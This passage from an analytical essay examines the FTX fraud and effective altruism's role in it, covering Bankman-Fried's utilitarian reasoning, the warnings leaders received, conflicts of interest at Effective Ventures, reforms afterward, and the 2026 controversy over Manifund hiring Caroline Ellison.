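Expected value can seem to justify gambling with other people's money. Suppose a trader secretly bets $1 billion of his customers' money. If he wins, he returns it and donates $1 billion in profit, and if he loses, the customers lose it all. If he thinks a donated dollar does 15 times as much good as a dollar in a customer's account, the bet has positive expected value whenever his chance of winning is above 1 in 16. Counting the chance of getting caught and the harm to every charity that relied on him could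 change his answer, but people who want to take a risk tend to underestimate both.

The movement's published position is that members may not do wrong to achieve good, however much good they expect. MacAskill and Pummer's 2020 definition of effective altruism rules out violating moral constraints, and MacAskill's 2022 book warned that history is full of people who did bad things while believing they were doing good. A few days after the collapse, in *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill wrote that the wish to improve the world "in no way justifies fraud". But he added that he had thought worries about people misusing the movement's ideas were speculative, and that he was "probably wrong".

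There is some evidence that Bankman-Fried rejected the ban. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, testified that he didn't think utilitarianism could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She was cooperating with the prosecution, but her testimony fits what he had said in public about being a utilitarian.

It is weaker evidence that effective altruism made Bankman-Fried think so. By TIME's account, he was already a utilitarian when he met MacAskill, who gave him a reason to get very rich. He also didn't spend the money as a single-minded altruist would. The appeals court found that he had used customers' funds for real estate, political contributions and investments. The Future Fund's $160 million was about 2 per cent of what customers lost, although he said he meant to give away far more later.

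The reasoning probably made it easier for Sam Bankman-Fried to excuse what he did, but nobody can tell from his case whether he would have been honest without it. The case shows that a published ban may not restrain someone who accepts the aim of doing the most good and thinks the ban is a mistake.

### Other causes have had crooked donors

Bernard Madoff, who ran a larger fraud, was treasurer of Yeshiva University's board. Allen Stanford, who sold billions of dollars of fraudulent certificates of deposit, sponsored a golf tournament that raised money for a children's hospital. Few people concluded that Jewish education or paediatrics leads to fraud. The comparison is only a partial defence of effective altruism, because neither man said he had gone into business to support the university or the hospital.

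One critic on the movement's forum argues that effective altruists have committed more than 10 per cent of the largest financial frauds in history, although they account for at most 0.1 per cent of start-ups. But there have been so few frauds on that scale that FTX alone could explain the 10 per cent. Bankman-Fried was also a vegan and an MIT graduate, and the same calculation would make either group look just as bad. Unlike veganism, effective altruism has an argument that a trader could use to excuse stealing. To find out whether people use it that way, one would have to compare everybody who took up earning to give with other people in the same jobs.

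### What the leaders had heard

In April 2018 Alameda's four other managers offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned. In their planning document, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". When he refused, all four left, along with about half of the 30 employees.

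According to TIME, at least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. Mac Aulay and others also warned Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund. They described dishonesty, poor accounting and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. In an email that TIME saw, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such worries as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019.

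None of these people warned of a specific crime. Prosecutors said the fraud began in 2019, after the managers had left. A former employee makes the same point in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*.

In *Personal reflections on FTX*, MacAskill (2024) recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, bad at managing conflict and always wanted to double down. He understood this as a dispute about how to run a company. The people who left had expected Alameda to fail, and he thought its success proved them wrong. Some of them seemed to agree. Former staff traded on FTX, and one of Bankman-Fried's harshest early critics told MacAskill after the collapse that they too had come to think the firm had overcome its problems. He says Bankman-Fried left the board because he was busy and added little to it.

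Two forum members find this incomplete. One notes that MacAskill lists only complaints about business, while TIME's sources say they also complained about ethics. The other gives little weight to the former staff who later warmed to FTX, because staying close to it meant staying close to its money. In November 2021 a third member, thinking of hacks and bad investments, had estimated that customers had a 10 per cent chance each year of losing their funds. That member lowered the figure to 5 per cent the following March, when forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of any default on customer funds that year at 1.3 per cent.

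Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud. Halperin (2023), who led the inquiry, says all three of Bankman-Fried's accomplices testified that only the four of them knew. But Effective Ventures has not published the details, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, by former board member Kagan, describes the inquiry as narrow and mainly about legal exposure. Even a 2024 forum post titled *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* calls it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader knew of the fraud or should have anticipated it.

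The leaders therefore probably didn't ignore a crime, but they had less excuse for recommending Bankman-Fried. His former colleagues had called him a liar, which was reason enough to stop praising him, even without proof of fraud. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to him as a possible investor. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

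### What each side gained

In 2022 about $33 million of the Future Fund's grants went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. He was both an unpaid adviser to the fund and a trustee of Effective Ventures. Beckstead was also a trustee while he ran the FTX Foundation. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the regulator for England and Wales, says it was unclear which organisation the two men were acting for at any given time. Until October 2022 the British charity didn't require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest. The regulator found no evidence that either man had acted against the charity's interests, and it praised the other trustees for acting quickly to protect the charity's funds after the collapse.

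Bankman-Fried gained at least as much from the association. Effective altruists supplied his first staff and his first large loans, on terms that TIME's sources say he could never have got elsewhere. FTX's advertisements described him as wanting to make "the biggest global impact for good". MacAskill publicly praised him for being a vegan and driving a Toyota Corolla. But Bankman-Fried lived in a $30 million penthouse in the Bahamas, which MacAskill had visited. MacAskill explains that ten people shared it, and that a tenth of the price was a tiny part of Bankman-Fried's $20 billion fortune.

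A TIME source who had worked closely with MacAskill called the leaders' attitude "greed for access to a bunch of money, but with a philosopher twist". Personal greed seems unlikely, since the grants went to charities, but wanting money for a good cause can distort judgement just as badly. If a leader believes another $100 million will save tens of thousands of lives, he has a strong motive to believe the donor has matured.

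In the end the movement lost much more than it gained. Effective Ventures had to give back its 2022 grants, dozens of projects lost money they had received or been promised, and the movement's reputation suffered.

### New rules and an old colleague

Effective Ventures now checks large donors more rigorously. But it had trouble with an earlier cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, and said in 2021 that it had a process for vetting donors. Its head accepts in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the organization made mistakes that hurt the community. A year after the collapse, members were only moderately satisfied with the community, though that doesn't measure how much they trust its leaders.

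MacAskill has left the board and says he will stay off boards for a while. He no longer assumes that effective altruists are more honest than other people of similar backgrounds. He thinks it would have helped more to ask about FTX's governance than about Bankman-Fried's character, because the company had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. He compares the movement to drivers in a 30 mph zone where everyone does 35, and thinks its members should now drive at 30. A forum member replied that Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that members need the courage to stop people like him more than they need to slow down themselves.

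In 2026 effective altruists had to decide how to treat Caroline Ellison, who had already served her sentence. Manifund, a platform that raises money for effective altruist projects, started her on a work trial on 13 July and hired her full-time on 10 August. She answered users under the name "Carol" for two months. Manifund revealed who she was on 11 September in the post *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026).

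Austin Chen, who hired Ellison, lost money in FTX himself. He writes that he believes in redemption, that she has admitted her faults and worked to repay creditors, and that a tool she built has already found several wrongly recorded transactions. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for the conference where he met his wife. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

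Jacobin reports "considerable uproar". Cate Hall commented that the decision showed "truly terrible judgment" and would damage other effective altruist organisations. Another reader thought most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had considered other candidates.

Chen is right that people who have served their sentences need to be able to work, and an employee whose code anyone can inspect has far less power than the head of a trading firm. But he could have given Ellison a job that didn't involve donors' transactions. He has apologised for the pseudonym but still defends using it. Donors couldn't decide whether they trusted Manifund with Ellison on its staff until September, after some of them had already dealt with "Carol" over the summer.
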